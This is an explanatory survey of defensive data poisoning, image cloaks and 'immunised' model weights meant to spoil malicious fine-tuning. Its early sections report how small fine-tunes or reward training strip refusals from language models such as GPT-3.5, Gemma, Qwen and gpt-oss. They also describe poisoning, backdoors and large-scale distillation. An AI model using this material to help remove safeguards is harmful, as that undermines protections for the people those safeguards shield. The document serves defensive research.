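# Defensive data poisoning against malicious fine-tuning

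## What defensive data poisoning is and what a malicious fine-tune needs

Defensive data poisoning means altering material before release so that anyone who later trains an AI model on it for a harmful purpose gets a model that works poorly. The material may be a photograph, a text, or the answers that a commercial chatbot gives its users. The method adapts an attack that security researchers have long studied, in which someone slips bad examples into another person's training data, and uses it to prevent harm.

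A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for using them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. The first round, pretraining, uses huge collections of text or pictures and costs far more than any later stage. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of fine-tuning an image generator on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock.

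Much fine-tuning now uses a shortcut called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where a layer of the model stores its weights in a matrix $W$, LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, LoRA adjusts 65,536. The reduction can be larger over a whole model. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) cites a roughly 10,000-fold reduction for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with results about as good as full fine-tuning. LoRA produces a small add-on file, also called "a LoRA", that anyone with the base model can load.

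Some developers keep their model weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor how people use it or recall the copies.

Developers also train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. This training is part of safety alignment. Refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, so further training can erase them. Malicious fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to make it do harm that its developer tried to prevent.

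Data poisoning ordinarily means changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the poisoner wants. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes poisons that lower overall performance, for instance by mislabeling examples, from backdoors, which leave the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Defensive poisoning mostly borrows from the first kind, because the poisoner wants the model to perform badly on at least one task.

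Papers on poisoning and fine-tuning use "attacker" and "defender" for different parties. In ordinary poisoning research, the attacker is the person who poisons the data. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for making text useless as training data, calls the owner who alters the text the defender and the person who trains on it the attacker. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the attackers are customers who upload harmful examples to a company's fine-tuning service, sometimes by accident, and the defender is the company. Here, "protector" means whoever alters data, outputs or weights before release to spoil later training, and "trainer" means whoever trains on what the protector released.

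### What each malicious fine-tune needs

The amount of data a malicious trainer needs depends on the purpose, and ranges from a handful of photographs to a large collection of scientific papers.

Training an image generator to reproduce a real person's face takes few pictures and little computing time. *DreamBooth* (2022) introduced a method that ties a new subject to a unique identifier in the prompt, using only three to five pictures of the subject. The same kind of training can pick up an artist's style from samples of their work. By 2025, hobbyists were doing this routinely. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where users share image models, and counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads. Four in five were LoRAs. According to model descriptions and tutorials, training required as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and around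 15 minutes. The researchers labelled roughly 2,000 models of real people by hand, and 96% of these depicted women.

Those counts stop in December 2024, and Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025. Sharing seems to have moved elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) records a spike in tool-sharing on the message board 4chan about two months after the removal. In early 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang followed links from 4chan to 864 sexually explicit LoRAs of specific people (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026).

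Such a model is trained on pictures of the victim, often ones the victim posted, so a protector may be able to alter them before the trainer collects them. However, Cui and colleagues describe tools that can undress or animate someone from a single photograph without any training on that person, which leaves no training for an alteration to spoil. These tools probably matter most for people who are not famous. Of the 24,105 sexual fakes in the 4chan sample, 55.8% showed non-celebrities. Among the images that the researchers traced to a model, SDXL, the image generator on which many celebrity LoRAs run, accounted for 36.4% of those showing celebrities and 18.2% of those showing non-celebrities.

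Removing a language model's refusals is different because the trainer needs nothing from the protector except the model. The classic demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples substantially undermined its safeguards. The training made five passes through the examples on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and cost less than $0.20. The result has held up on later models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), an ordinary LoRA run on ten harmful examples left Google's small open-weight model Gemma-2-2B complying with more than 70% of adversarial requests, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with 72% to 79%. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), a small LoRA run also undid the safeguards of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

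Ten examples suffice because the model is already able to answer harmful requests, and training only has to remove its tendency to refuse. This does little damage to the model's other abilities. When Huang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a harmless training set for Llama-2-7B, a larger harmful share made the model more harmful but barely changed its accuracy on the harmless task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) rewarded the larger gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. Poisoning published data is very unlikely to prevent this kind of fine-tuning, because a person can write ten examples by hand.

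Teaching a model hazardous knowledge that it lacks is much harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the text they used to pretrain models of 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, as a malicious trainer would, and measured it with harmless proxy questions. The models still substantially resisted an attack that made two passes through a specialised scientific collection of about 24,000 documents. The attack used 305 million tokens, or word fragments, over 10,000 training steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia processors.

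Wallace and colleagues assumed a trainer with more resources: technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to gather expert data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They note that a novice probably lacks the expertise it took to assemble some of the biology datasets. Even with these resources, gpt-oss scored below o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests. Such a malicious trainer does depend on other people's texts, but these are largely scientific literature, which the protector mostly does not own and which honest scientists also read.

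### Where a protector can act

The most obvious place is the data that the trainer will collect. Glaze, a tool for artists, faintly changes pictures so that a model learns the wrong style from them; Anti-DreamBooth does something similar for portraits; TextCloak rewrites text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective alterations to images, put the common structure into a formula. The protector replaces an image $x$ with $\tilde{x} = T(x)$, subject to two conditions:

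$$d(x,\tilde{x}) \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(g(\tilde{x})) \neq y.$$

The left-hand condition keeps the visible change $d$ under a small budget $\epsilon$, so that people can still enjoy the picture. In the other condition, $F$ is the unwanted use, $y$ is the output that $F$ is meant to produce, and $g$ is anything the trainer does to the picture beforehand, such as compressing it or trying to clean it. The protector has to choose $T$ before release, usually without knowing $F$ or $g$. In practice, the protector designs the alteration on a surrogate, a model they do have, and hopes that the effect transfers, meaning that it also occurs on the trainer's model.

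A company that sells access to a model can instead alter the model's outputs to defend against distillation, the training of a weaker "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers. Companies normally use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own products, but outsiders can do it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because the protector's model produces every example that the trainer copies, the protector is in an unusually strong position.

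One way to use that position is antidistillation sampling, described in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). A language model writes by drawing one token after another from a list of probabilities. The protector keeps a small stand-in student, estimates how much training on each candidate token would harm that student's performance, and raises the probability of the harmful ones. Raising these probabilities further makes the teacher's answers worse, but the student's accuracy falls faster. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead has the teacher's answers rewritten. It counts the defense as successful if the student loses more than $\delta$ in accuracy compared with a student trained on the unaltered answers, while the teacher loses at most $\epsilon$. The teacher's loss is limited because paying customers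 also receive the altered answers.

The remaining place to intervene is the weights that the trainer will start from. Before release, developers can prepare a model so that harmful fine-tuning fails, takes more resources or ruins the model. Researchers call such a model immunised. Chan and colleagues point to an early proof of concept in which fine-tuning a pretrained model for one designated harmful task became as hard as training from random weights. Strictly, this is not data poisoning, because nobody touches the trainer's data. It belongs in the comparison because it has the same goal and doesn't need the trainer to collect anything the protector wrote or photographed. It therefore covers a trainer with ten handwritten examples, whom poisoned data would never reach, but not one who starts from somebody else's model.

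The line between poisoned data and prepared weights is not always clear. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, also trained their own models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, and so poisoned them in advance. They found no convincing benefit over leaving the real material out.

### What it means for a fine-tune to fail

A malicious trainer usually wants a model that does the harmful task and still works. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, a study of fifteen defences for language models, express these goals with two losses. The harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the model's average error in predicting harmful answers to harmful requests, and the capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is its average error on tasks that measure general ability. The trainer needs both losses to be low, so a protector succeeds by keeping either one high.

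"Fail" can mean that the model gains no harmful ability, so $\mathcal{L}_h$ hardly falls during the fine-tune. Zloczower and colleagues call defences with this aim anchoring. It can also mean that the model is ruined, which they call self-destruction. In that case $\mathcal{L}_h$ falls but $\mathcal{L}_c$ rises with it, leaving a model that no longer refuses but also no longer makes much sense. The trainer would quickly notice the damage and could try again from the original weights.

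A weaker defense lets the malicious fine-tune succeed eventually, but only with more steps, data or skill. Whether that counts as protection depends on who the trainer is. Making a twenty-cent job a thousand times more expensive brings it to $200, which would deter a bored amateur but nobody with a serious purpose. The trainer also sets the budget after seeing the release, when the protector can no longer respond.

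Another possible outcome is a model that gives unreliable results. A student model trained on rewritten answers, or a model trained on unlearnable examples (data altered so that models trained on it do poorly on normal data), may look fine during training but make errors in use. A trainer who tests only on the altered material may not notice the errors. An unreliable face generator might produce pictures of a stranger. An unreliable model for technical instructions gives an unknown mixture of right and wrong answers, which is harder to count as a success for the protector.

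Most of the evidence on these outcomes comes from research that did not set out to stop malicious fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues count five research communities that developed protective alterations largely independently, with separate vocabularies and incompatible measures of success. Their goals included facial privacy, control over how one's pictures are used, and proof of where an image came from. Zhao and colleagues want to stop companies from training on text without consent, and work on distillation mainly aims to protect a developer's investment. Only the research on immunised models has addressed malicious trainers from the start.

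The borrowed methods suit some cases better than others. TextCloak succeeds if a model trained on the altered text does badly at the task that the text teaches. This matters for a trainer who needs a specialised corpus, but hardly matters for one who wants to strip refusals from a model that can already do the task. The methods fit best for pictures of people, because the unauthorised trainer whom privacy researchers want to stop and a maker of sexual deepfakes want the same thing from the same photographs.

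## Formal analysis: when a poison released in advance can work

A protector who alters data has to predict what somebody else's training will do with it. This is a two-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, state it for pictures in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

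In the right-hand part, the trainer collects altered pictures $x_i+\delta_i$ with their labels $y_i$ and looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss on them. In the left-hand part, the protector chooses the alterations $\delta_i$ to make the resulting model do as badly as possible on new, unaltered pictures. Most experiments set the budget $\epsilon$ at 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

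For very simple models, the protector can solve the trainer's problem exactly and then work out the best alteration. This isn't possible for neural networks, because the protector would have to trace the effect of a small change to one picture through the whole training run, and do so again for every further improvement to the alteration. Practical methods therefore solve an easier problem on a surrogate model, and the solution may not work for the original problem.

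### Lowering the loss or raising it

The two best-known substitutes push the training loss in opposite directions. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, lower it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

One way to poison images is to train a surrogate model for a few steps, alter the images to reduce its loss, and repeat until it makes almost no errors on them. Training changes a model's weights only in response to loss, so a model learns almost nothing from an example with almost no loss.

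Fowl and colleagues raise the loss instead. They train a surrogate on clean pictures, freeze its weights at $\theta^*$, and solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

A photograph of a hen might then carry faint features that the surrogate associates with ostriches, while the label still reads "hen". A model trained on many such pictures learns the wrong meaning for those features. As a check, the researchers replaced the labels with the surrogate's wrong predictions. The same altered pictures were then almost as useful for training as clean ones, because they still contained information that matched the new labels.

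The two groups disagree about whether raising the loss works. Huang, Ma and colleagues reported that it did not stop a network from learning when every picture received its own noise. Fowl and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. A common image-recognition network scored 94.56% after training on clean pictures, 19.85% with the loss-lowering noise and 6.25% with the loss-raising noise, which is worse than guessing. Fowl and colleagues optimised each alteration for 250 steps, compared with 20 in the earlier study, which may explain part of the difference in results.

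### Why a planted shortcut wins

To explain why opposite objectives have the same effect, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for something the different kinds of noise have in common. They trained a linear classifier, a very simple model, on the noise without the pictures, giving each piece of noise the label of its picture. The classifier reached at least 91.5% training accuracy on every kind of noise they tried, compared with 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Both objectives had therefore produced patterns that reveal the label. The researchers then generated label-revealing patterns directly, without optimisation, and these worked about as well as the optimised noise. Generating them for ImageNet, a much larger picture collection, took seconds instead of dozens of hours.

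A toy example with made-up numbers shows why such a pattern displaces the real content. Suppose a learner sorts pictures into two equally common classes and can use only one feature, whichever is right most often in training. The real feature, perhaps the object's shape, is right 84% of the time. The protector adds a faint mark to the training pictures that matches the label 100% of the time, so the learner uses the mark. Clean test pictures have no useful mark, so the learner can only guess and gets half of them right.

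Now let a share $c$ of the training examples be clean. On those the mark is right half the time, by luck, so its overall training accuracy is

$$(1-c)\cdot 1+c\cdot\tfrac12=1-\tfrac{c}{2}.$$

The real feature is still right 84% of the time, so it beats the shortcut when $1-c/2<0.84$, or when more than 32% of the data is clean. The protection works completely at 31% clean data and has no effect at 33%. If the real feature is right with probability $a$, the threshold is $2(1-a)$. For a feature that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is only 10%, so the shortcut protects least when the real content is easiest to learn.

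Real networks combine many features and show no such abrupt change, but diluting the poison with clean data still weakens the defense. When Huang, Ma and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean, the trained network reached about 87% accuracy, compared with 84.3% when trained on the clean fifth alone. The altered images contributed very little to the network's accuracy, which is what someone protecting their own photographs wants. But sabotaging a malicious fine-tune requires poisoned data that makes the model worse, and these images did not.

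The shortcut account is also incomplete. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a linear classifier trained on altered CIFAR-10 pictures still gets over 30% of clean ones right, while a deep network can drop to 10%. If simple shortcuts fully explained the damage, the linear classifier should do at least as badly. Some effective noise also isn't linearly separable. The paper instead proposes measuring the mutual information between the features a network extracts from clean and altered pictures, which is roughly how much one set of features reveals about the other. Across the methods compared, larger drops in this measure tended to accompany larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. That is decent evidence for a link. Estimates of mutual information are often unreliable for data with many dimensions, so the researchers used four estimators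 and found similar trends.

### The order of moves

The two-level formula has the trainer follow one fixed recipe. In reality the trainer can choose a recipe after seeing the data. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all the ways in which the trainer could clean the data and train on it, the protector's problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathrm{Err}\big(A(D+\delta)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Err}$ is the finished model's error on clean data. The minimum runs over everything in $\mathcal{A}$, so a new training method can only lower the protector's result or leave it unchanged. $\mathcal{A}$ also includes methods that nobody had invented when the protector released the pictures, as Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, stress in their version of this argument.

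Who wins can depend on who moves first. Suppose the protector can plant either a fine-grained mark or a coarse one, and the trainer has a filter for each, but using both filters together ruins the pictures. The protector has to commit first, so a trainer who recognises the mark can pick the right filter and win every time. A trainer who doesn't recognise it can train one model with each filter, provided there is some way to tell which model came out well. If the trainer had to commit first, the protector would plant the mark that the chosen filter doesn't remove and win every time.

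A protector can try to plan for the trainer's likely replies, such as adversarial training, in which the trainer keeps adding small worst-case changes to the examples so that the model stops relying on faint patterns. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds a third level to the optimisation, so that the protector looks for noise that lowers the loss even after those changes. This extends protection to one more method in $\mathcal{A}$, but the trainer still moves last. In their survey of protective alterations, Zhang and colleagues accordingly warn that success against trainers who are unaware of the protection is little evidence of success against those who know of it.

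### What the poison must meet

A poison can stop a determined trainer only if the trainer needs the poisoned data, cannot replace or clean it, and cannot tell that training has failed.

The simplest condition to judge is whether the attacker needs someone else's data. An attacker who wants a model to generate a particular woman's face needs pictures of her, but one who wants to remove a chat model's refusals doesn't need anyone else's data.

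Altered pictures may replace only some of the clean ones, because older pictures of the same woman may already be online or friends may have posted their own. With about 20 pictures in the training set, the toy learner above would need seven clean ones to ignore the mark. Even if a protector alters every new photograph, the protection depends on how many clean ones the trainer can find.

Cleaning is hard to rule out because the alteration has to be faint enough for people to accept the picture. The trainer can usually accept a similarly small change, such as some blurring or compression, and if this erases the alteration, the picture is still good enough to train on.

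The remaining requirement, that the trainer cannot recognise failure, matters because the others usually hold only in part. Suppose that ten datasets are available and protectors have poisoned six. A trainer who can test the finished model picks a dataset at random, trains on it, and moves on to another if the result is bad. With four good datasets among ten, this takes on average

$$\frac{10+1}{4+1}=2.2$$

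tries, and never more than seven. Even if protectors poison nine of the ten, the average rises only to 5.5. A trainer who cannot test has a 40% chance of ending up with a good model after one try. Training on the other nine datasets as well doesn't improve those odds, because nothing shows which of the ten models to use.

Such a trainer can also pool all ten datasets. If they are equally large and the poison is the mark from the toy example, the pool is 40% clean, and the real feature outweighs the mark. So even when the trainer can't test, the poison protects only if the trainer keeps the datasets separate or a smaller share of the data is clean.

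How easily a trainer can test a model depends on what the model is for. A glance at a generated face shows whether it looks like the victim, and asking a chat model one forbidden question shows whether it still refuses. Testing on held-out altered pictures can mislead, though, because the planted mark also predicts the right answer on those. Technical instructions are the hardest to check, since finding an error may take expertise or a laboratory. However, protectors control few of the texts that teach hazardous technical knowledge, and where the trainer does need particular data, as with pictures of a person, the results are easy to check.

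### Provable unlearnability

Since experiments can only cover training methods that exist, some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, start from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1-\max_{c}\,p(y=c\mid x)\Big].$$

If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show cats and 30% show dogs, even the best possible classifier, which always guesses "cat" for these pictures, will mislabel 30% of them. The defender alters the pictures to increase this unavoidable error.

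Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the method estimates them for each picture by taking a weighted vote among the labels of all the others, in which similar pictures count for more. It then changes the pictures in small steps that make these votes less decisive, and pulls back any change that exceeds the budget. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.057 to 0.245.

A network trained entirely on the altered pictures scored 28.1%. When only half the training set was altered, accuracy was 69.7%, well below the 91.2% from training on the clean half alone, so the altered pictures actively damaged the model. In the same test, the older loss-lowering noise of Huang, Ma and colleagues added nothing but did no damage, leaving accuracy at 92.5%. Adversarial training on the altered pictures brought accuracy back to 74.5%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call such a model largely unusable,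 but it has recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The guarantee itself is much weaker than the word "provably" suggests. The theorem states that, with small enough steps, the *estimated* Bayes error of the altered set will not be lower than that of the original. It promises no particular increase. A separate result shows that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of examples $n$ grows, with an error of at most

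$$C_1\sigma^2+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma^{d}}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the data, $\sigma$ sets how near a neighbour must be to count, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $\sigma=0.5$, every extra dimension doubles the number of examples needed to keep the second term the same, and pictures have a great many dimensions. For colour images the method also measures similarity inside a known network, which the trainer has no reason to use.

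A more basic problem is that the Bayes error of the altered pictures limits how accurately anyone can label altered pictures, while the trainer wants to label clean ones. Accuracy on either kind can be much higher than on the other. If someone flips a fifth of the labels in a two-class set at random, no classifier can be expected to score above 80% on that set, yet a model trained on enough of it can label clean pictures almost perfectly. A planted shortcut makes altered pictures trivially easy to label, but the model trained on them can't label clean ones.

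Besides, people can still recognise the altered pictures, because the budget $\epsilon$ is there to keep them recognisable. An accurate rule for labelling those pictures therefore exists, so their true Bayes error can't be high, even if the estimate is. A network that starts from random weights may fail to find that rule from altered data alone, but a malicious fine-tune starts from a pretrained model that has already learned a lot from clean data. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, ordinary unlearnable examples are less effective against strong pretrained models. The experiments show a real effect, but I would not rely on the theorem for protection against an unknown trainer.

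*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound on the right quantity, accuracy on clean data. The bound holds with high probability, but only for models whose weights lie in a region around those of the protector's surrogate, and nothing keeps a real trainer's model inside that region. In the paper's own warning example, a network trained on loss-lowering noise had an accuracy of around 10%. Brief further training on clean images, amounting to 5% to 10% of CIFAR-10, raised its accuracy to nearly 80% and barely changed its weights.

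### Conditions for an immunised model

A developer who prepares a model's weights before release also moves first. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) defines success in terms of the trainer's budget, counted in training steps. The trainer fine-tunes on a harmful dataset for as many steps as the budget allows. The protector chooses a harmfulness measure $f$ and a threshold $\phi$ that the model should not cross. An immunised model $M^*$ must meet four conditions.

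Resistance can be strong or weak. Under strong resistance, $f(M^*_t)\le\phi$ after any number of steps $t$. Under weak resistance, the model eventually crosses the threshold $\phi$, and the protector tries to make this take more steps than the trainer can run.

Stability means that the immunised model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Without this condition, a developer could immunise a model by making it useless for any task. Rosati and colleagues add that the model should not become easier to misuse in other ways, for instance through cleverly worded prompts.

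Generalisation means that a model prepared with one set of harmful examples should also resist fine-tuning on others, because the protector does not know what data the trainer will use. In the easier version, both sets come from the same domain, such as toxic text. In the harder version, the domains differ, as when the protector prepares the model against toxic text and the trainer fine-tunes it to answer harmful questions.

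Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model on harmless tasks in about the usual number of steps. This condition is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from malicious trainers. Rosati and colleagues recommend it anyway, because otherwise many honest users would have a reason to break the protection.

The definition excludes anyone who can afford to train a model from scratch. It also covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer supplies example answers, so it leaves out the reward-based training that Wallace and colleagues used on gpt-oss. Finally, a budget measured in steps doesn't account for skill, and a trainer who knows how the protection works may need far fewer steps than one who doesn't.

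Resistance and trainability can conflict. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analyse this for a linear model whose trainer keeps the released features fixed and trains only a final layer. The speed of training depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss. After $t$ steps, the squared distance to the best weights has shrunk at least to a fraction

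$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t}$$

of its starting value. With $\kappa=10$, 66 steps guarantee a thousandfold reduction. With $\kappa=10{,}000$, the same guarantee takes about 69,000. An immunised model, on this definition, has a much larger $\kappa$ for the harmful task than the raw data would give, and no larger $\kappa$ for the harmless one.

Whether such a model exists depends on the data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that if the harmful and harmless datasets vary along exactly the same main directions, no preparation can make one task as slow as possible and the other as fast as possible. Real models are not linear, so this result is only suggestive, but it implies that immunisation may be difficult where dangerous and legitimate work draw on the same knowledge, as in much of biology. The definition also compares the immunised features with the raw data, and the harmful task remains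 easier to learn from the raw data. A trainer who noticed the slowdown could therefore ignore the released features. Doing so would lose nothing in the linear case, but with a large pretrained model it would mean giving up most of the model's value.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a later paper by Rosati and others, proves a more general negative result. A trainer with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, and the effort required grows only linearly with the size of the model. These methods can still weakly resist accidental misuse and unskilled trainers, but stopping a skilled trainer would require a method that works in some other way.

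## Laboratory tests of cloaked images

A cloak is a faint change to a picture that makes a model learn the wrong face, person or style from it. Most early evidence about cloaks comes from their inventors, who altered pictures, trained a model on them and checked what it had learned. Later work followed the pattern of four tools from 2020 to 2023. Anti-DreamBooth is the most relevant to malicious fine-tuning because it is meant to stop a stranger from training an image generator on someone's photographs. The older tool Fawkes, built against face recognition, is the simplest example of how a cloak works.

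### Computing a cloak

An image model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its features. Similar pictures, such as photographs of one person, get similar numbers. A cloak hardly changes how a photograph looks, but it makes the features unlike those of the person's other photographs.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, used this against companies that build face-recognition systems from photographs on the web. Suppose that Alice wants to protect her pictures. Fawkes looks through a public collection of faces and picks a person $T$ whose features are very different from hers. For each of Alice's photographs $x$, it takes a photograph $x_T$ of that person and solves

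$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the surrogate, a face-recognition network that computes the features. The program changes the pixels in 1,000 small steps, each bringing Alice's features closer to those of $T$. It applies a penalty if the visible change $|\delta|$ exceeds the budget $\rho$.

A recogniser trained on the cloaked photographs learns to associate Alice with the area near $T$. When a street camera later takes an uncloaked picture of her, the picture's features fall in her real place on the map, and the recogniser misidentifies her as whichever other person is closest. This requires other people on the map. The cloak worked 68% of the time with two people in the system and over 99% of the time with more than six.

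When Alice and the company used the same network, the recogniser never identified her in new, unaltered photographs. When they used different networks, the cloak moved her features much less. Shan and colleagues restored protection to between 95% and 100% by adversarially training the surrogate before computing the cloak. A cloak that still works against such a network has to alter features that other networks also use.

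The researchers then uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author to three commercial services and tested the services on 32 uncloaked ones. Basic cloaks protected fully against Microsoft's service, but only 34% of the time against Amazon's and never against Face++, a Chinese service. Cloaks from the hardened surrogate worked every time on all three. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one person. When the researchers hardened the company's network much more than Alice's, protection fell to 64%.

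### Glaze and the imitation of artists

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that Fawkes-style cloaks did not stop image generators from imitating an artist. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity. A generator's features also describe objects, positions and colours, because it has to redraw the whole picture from them. A cloak that alters all of these reaches the limit on how much it may change the image before it has changed the style much.

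Glaze gets around this by making a second version of the artwork in another style, such as the same scene as Van Gogh might have painted it. The two versions differ in style and little else, so moving the features of one towards the other mainly changes the style:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\,\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<p.$$

$\Omega(x,T)$ is the artwork repainted in the target style $T$, which Glaze picks at random from styles that are fairly far from the artist's own. The surrogate $\Phi$ turns pictures into features and is normally taken from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight generator. The budget $p$ limits the visible change as measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people.

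The researchers imitated 195 historical painters and four working artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on most of an artist's work and used it to generate new pictures. In the main survey, 1,156 artists judged the results, and 151 of them also took part in a longer follow-up. Each judge saw four imitations next to four originals and rated how well the protection had worked. For the working artists, 4.6% of judges called the protection successful when the training pictures were uncloaked, and 94.3% when they were cloaked. For the historical painters, the figure rose from 4.2% to 93.3%.

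The judges answered the same question in both cases, so a general wish to see Glaze succeed is unlikely to explain such a large gap. They may still be the wrong judges, because a customer who wants a cheap substitute might accept a picture that an artist calls a failed imitation. Several judges said they could tell an imitation from the original on close inspection but doubted that the public would notice.

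Glaze's protection also stayed above 90% with a different surrogate and was about 92% against scenario.gg, a commercial imitation service whose model the researchers did not know. More than 92% of the artists said they would post work with this much visible change. About a third would accept four times the budget, which leaves obvious marks.

### Anti-DreamBooth and fakes of a real person

*Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) addresses the fine-tuning of an image generator on a few photographs of a person to make fakes. The method tries to disrupt this training directly, and its most successful version uses no target identity.

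Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a picture, and the model has to predict that noise from the noisy picture $x_t$ and a caption $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big\|^2.$$

Here $t$ sets the amount of noise. A model that predicts noise well can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears. The protector wants a model trained on altered photographs of a person to have a high loss on the unaltered ones.

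*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) calls this two-level problem a "bootstrap paradox". The simplest approach, used by Fowl and colleagues, is to raise the loss of a frozen surrogate trained on clean pictures. Anti-DreamBooth's best version instead repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the surrogate on clean photographs, uses that copy to improve the alterations, and then trains the surrogate itself on the altered pictures. The surrogate thus comes to resemble the model that the malicious trainer would get.

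The experiment covered 50 people from each of two face collections, with four protected photographs per person. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these photographs, generated 30 pictures for each prompt, and ran face-recognition software on the results. For the VGGFace2 collection, protection raised the share of pictures without a detectable face from 7% to 63%. When the software did detect a face, its similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. Protection was much weaker for the CelebA-HQ collection, where 31% of pictures had no detectable face and similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

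Forty people also looked at sets of six generated pictures. Without protection, they counted an average of 4.72 good-quality pictures per set and 3.70 that showed the right person. With protection, the averages fell to 0.42 and 1.16, so at most 7% of the protected model's pictures were both good and recognisable. This would frustrate someone who wants a reliable tool, but someone who needs only one convincing fake can generate a few hundred pictures and keep the best. The averages don't show how many of the 50 people would be safe from that.

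The effect held for LoRA training, with no detectable face in 64% of the pictures generated afterward, compared with 6% without protection. Alterations designed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on version 2.1, a closely related model.

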